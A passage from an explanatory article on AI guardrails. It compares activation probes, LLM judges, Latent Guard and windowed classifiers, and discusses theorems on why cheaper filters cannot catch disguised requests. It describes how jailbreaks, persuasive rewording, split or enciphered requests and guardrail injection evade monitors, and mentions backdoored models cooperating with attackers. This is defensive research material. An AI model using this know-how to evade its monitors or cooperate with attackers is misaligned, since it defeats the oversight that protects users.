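A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error, lower than the probe or the judge alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could outperform the judge at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that cascade would escalate about 2% of prompts rather than 8%, so the two figures probably describe different settings. The error bars were wide and overlapped for most settings.

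This error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Such an average can hide large differences, as the separate results for two probes and the judge show.

| Error | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
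| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful ones that score 5, while all the others score −3. The average is almost exactly −3. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the score of a harmful passage.

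Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, which is false alarms on long prompts. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 windows has a 59% chance of at least one. Several probes that used a maximum flagged many ordinary long prompts, and the worst flagged 82% of them. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

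These results raise the question of whether Anthropic's probe, which can flag an answer at any token, would raise many false alarms on very long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes, while the long prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000. A simple probe with an exponential moving average, tested by Kramár and colleagues, flagged 13.55% of the ordinary long prompts. That probe lacked Anthropic's weighted training, though, and Anthropic's low flag rate on real traffic suggests that false alarms were not a serious problem there.

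The selected probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as the judge. In a cascade, many of these attacks could score below t₀ and never reach the judge, which might have caught them. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Both may be right, since attackers may still be able to manipulate the representations even if doing so is harder.

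The 42% of attacks missed here and the 1.4% attack success rate against Anthropic's probe are not comparable. Google DeepMind's probe used only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also used the answer, and an attack in Anthropic's test succeeded only if the answer was harmful. Harmful hacking requests also closely resemble ordinary programming and defensive security work. Despite these limits, Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

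### Latent Guard

When an attack gets the protected model to answer, a probe can catch it only if the model's activations still indicate that the request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that they often do. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the activations at the last token of the user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

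To test this, the researchers asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm and shifted its activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. This changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes", while a shift in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "no". This suggests that a jailbreak can suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

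Latent Guard uses this separation as a guardrail. Zhao and colleagues first averaged the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each layer, which gave two reference vectors, μ_harmful and μ_harmless. For a new request with activations h, they compute

score = average over all layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the average similarity is 0.62 to the harmful reference and 0.55 to the harmless one, the score is the difference, 0.07, and Latent Guard flags the request because it is positive. Latent Guard needs no second model and no training beyond these averages, and the result is available before the protected model writes its first token.

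Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on requests that the protected models had handled wrongly. Each cell below shows Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard's second, both in per cent.

| Protected model | Jailbreaks with added suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak templates | Plain harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
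|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 / 100 | 41.6 / 0 | 100 / 76 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 100 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 / 99.2 | 65 / 6.8 | 100 / 50 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 78.5 / 50 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 / 97.8 | 75 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 91.6 / 50 |

Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. These results are more informative than an ordinary detection rate because the protected model had already failed on every attack in the table, so they estimate how often the guardrail fails when the model does.

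On Llama 2, Latent Guard did worst on persuasive rewording, missing 58% of the attacks. It missed 35% on Llama 3 and 25% on Qwen2. In some of these attacks, the rewording changed the harmfulness score itself, so the activations resembled those of a harmless request. Llama Guard, a separate model that reads the text, missed more of these persuasive attacks than Latent Guard did, so using a separate model does not necessarily fix this weakness.

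The harmless requests in the table are ones that the protected model had wrongly refused, so the results don't measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Latent Guard uses a fixed threshold of zero, which Zhao and colleagues say may not be the best value. The models are far smaller than Claude or Gemini, and the attackers did not adapt their prompts to Latent Guard.

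## Can a guardrail that computes less than the model catch everything?

A guardrail is practical to run because it does less computation than the model it protects, but this also limits what it can catch. If the protected model has the resources to interpret a text and the guardrail does not, the guardrail cannot evaluate that text.

For the attack to succeed, the disguised request must also look harmless, because a guard doesn't have to understand a text to block it. A guard that has never learned Welsh can still block every message in Welsh, though it would block the harmless ones too. The problem arises when the guard can hardly distinguish disguised requests from ordinary ones. If δ is the small difference that it can still detect, then

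|P(flag | disguised request) − P(flag | harmless request)| ≤ δ

If δ is 1 percentage point and the guard flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, it catches at most 1.1% of the disguised ones. To catch half of the disguised requests, it would have to flag at least 49% of the harmless ones.

### Limits that more computation does not remove

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define a filter as a function that returns a permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text. They prove two limits on filters that decide whether to permit a text based on its meaning.

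Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can judge every piece of code correctly, however much it computes. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that detecting malware is hard on real computers too.

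The other limit also holds for texts of bounded length, but only for filters that read nothing except the output. Its proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible re-encoding a user describes, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when the user can decode it. Any output could then be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. The proof needs no cryptography, because the filter fails for lack of information rather than computing power.

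The standard is so strict that it would forbid a soup recipe because some user might have arranged for it to stand for something else. A filter that blocks only likely disguises fails this standard but can still stop many attacks. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the output proof doesn't apply to filters that read input and output together, and that they didn't consider filters that use the model's internal values. They recommend ordinary security measures, such as access controls and user monitoring.

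### Filters that run faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap in computing power between a guardrail and the model it protects. The paper assumes that an operator can try prompts on the model while training a filter but cannot inspect the model's internals.

Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart. On the harmless prompts, this model almost always behaves like an ordinary one.

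The proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed number of steps in sequence, so extra chips don't help. Unlike the filter, the model has time to solve it.

Three more theorems cover stronger filters under other conditions. In the table, "polynomial time" means that a filter's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Any guard an operator could realistically run meets this limit.

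| Theorem | The filter reads | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A specially constructed model |
| 2 | Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| 3 | Prompt | Any polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption exists | The model holds the private key that matches a public one |
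| 4 | Prompt and answer | Polynomial-time filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Neither the model nor the filter can check the harm directly |

The detailed proof of Theorem 1 needs more than the table suggests, because it relies on one particular time-lock puzzle from 1996. Ball and colleagues leave open whether other time-lock puzzles would work. Decades of experience support the belief that nobody can solve the 1996 puzzle much faster than intended, but there is no proof, and a quantum computer could break it.

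Theorems 2 and 3 describe a model that cooperates with the attacker, as a model with a planted back door might. Theorem 4 concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as the paper's example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem doesn't apply to answers that a reader can easily see are harmful, such as plain instructions for making a weapon.

### From the theorems to deployed guardrails

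Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no such filter can protect. They do not prove this for every model, and they acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claims more broadly that any safety system with fewer computational resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. This broader claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

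The theorem also requires the filter to do far less computing than the puzzle takes. If the puzzle takes t steps, the proof covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, if ε were 0.5 and t were a million, the filter would have to finish in well under 1,000 steps. The proof doesn't cover a guard that does a ninth of the protected model's work, like the 8-billion-parameter guard in the earlier cost example.

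However, the gap in sequential steps can be much larger than the gap in total work. A guard with 32 layers that gives a one-token verdict runs 32 layers in sequence. A protected model with 80 layers that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning runs 400,000, or 12,500 times as many. A reasoning guardrail narrows this gap by writing an analysis.

Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting what had seemed a purely theoretical flaw in Ethereum programs. There is more direct evidence that guardrails are vulnerable. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers found disguised requests that Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could interpret but their filters could not.

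In cases the theorem doesn't cover, many disguises look unusual, and a guard can learn to flag the disguise itself. Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first guard in a cascade could also escalate any text it can't interpret, but it would have to detect that it can't interpret the text, and Theorem 1 describes a case where it would fail to detect this.

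### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise takes effort to decode, so it can also make the protected model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. They trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers, and checked whether the answers were correct. In relative terms, the loss is

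jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

The eight jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 92%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss for two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

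Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort.

The performance loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires much reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants facts therefore loses less than one who needs help with a long project.

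These results also illustrate the resource gap. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not, and Anthropic built the second-stage classifier of its production system from Haiku 4.5. If developers improve the protected model but keep the same guard, the gap widens and the attacker's loss shrinks. Still, most of the 28 jailbreaks failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers. This may be largely because the classifiers were trained to recognise disguises, whether or not they can decode them.

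One automated attack got past the deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the attack steered the classifier without altering the question. If so, this was guardrail injection, and the guard failed on a question it had the resources to process correctly.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They tested one family of models, using harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they kept the best result from ten ways of prompting the model, so a less skilled attacker would probably lose more of the model's capability.

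### Using what the protected model has worked out

An output check can evaluate a plain-language answer no matter how well the attacker disguised the request. To evade this check, the attacker must also get the model to disguise the answer in a way the user can still read, which makes the model's task harder.

The prompt often contains the key to the disguise, which also helps an exchange classifier if it has enough computing power to use that key. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into pieces often became detectable once the protected model started reassembling them in its response.

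The protected model may also write out the decoded request in its reasoning before it answers. A guardrail that reads this reasoning can understand the request without decoding it. But the model may decode the request without writing it down, and not every guardrail checks the reasoning.

Activation probes avoid part of the problem in a similar way, because they use the protected model's own processing of the text. The theorems on prompt filters do not cover probes, because those filters have no access to the model's internals while running.

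*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests whether ending the text with a short request to classify the input makes the model's activations more informative. The request consistently improved detection on benchmarks that the probe had not seen in training. Even a request that named no real criterion helped the probe rank malicious inputs above harmless ones. Naming the actual criterion made the probe more precise at low false positive rates. The tests used single chat-style messages, so the gain may not carry over to long conversations or an agent's tool results.

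A probe can detect a hidden meaning only after the model has worked it out. If the model decodes a request while writing its answer, a probe that scores only the prompt runs too early. The activations may also resemble those of a harmless request, as tests of Latent Guard showed. Glukhov and colleagues expect that it would be hard to prove that any method based on internal values is reliable.

### A guard that reads fewer tokens

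A guard can also miss harmful text because it never processes that text. Every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Groq, a company that hosts both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, lists a window of 512 tokens for each in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* and *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. If a user submits a document of 100,000 tokens and the system gives the guard only the first 512, the guard processes about 0.5% of what the protected model processes.

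Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and checking them in parallel. Covering 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 / 512 = 195.3, so 196 windows. With no overlap, however, a boundary can cut a malicious passage in two, leaving neither window with enough of it to recognise. If neighbouring windows share o tokens, an input of L tokens requires

number of windows = (L − o) / (512 − o), rounded up

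The costs below use Groq's price for the 86-million-parameter version, $0.04 per million tokens.

| Overlap | Windows | Tokens processed | Cost | Longest passage certain to fit in one window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 100,000 | 0.40 cents | 1 token |
| 128 tokens | 261 | 133,280 | 0.53 cents | 129 tokens |
| 256 tokens | 390 | 199,584 | 0.80 cents | 257 tokens |

By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, the guard needs only about 0.25% as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model reading the same document, even with the largest overlap. A classifier this small can therefore check the whole document with little extra computation. A guard with 8 billion parameters and a window of 8,192 tokens would need only 13 windows without overlap, but it would add about 11% to the larger model's computation.

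As with probes on long prompts, false alarms add up across windows. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it flags 18% of harmless documents with 196 windows and 32% of those with 390. To bring the rate for 196-window documents back to 0.1%, the operator would need a threshold that flags only about one harmless window in 196,000, and the guard would then miss more attacks. Errors within one document are probably related, which would reduce the share of harmless documents flagged.

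Splitting the text also prevents the guard from connecting distant passages. A BERT-type classifier compares every token in its window with every other. That makes about 51 million comparisons for 196 separate windows, while a single window of 100,000 tokens would require 10 billion. Splitting saves computation by skipping all comparisons between windows, including those between distant parts of the same request.
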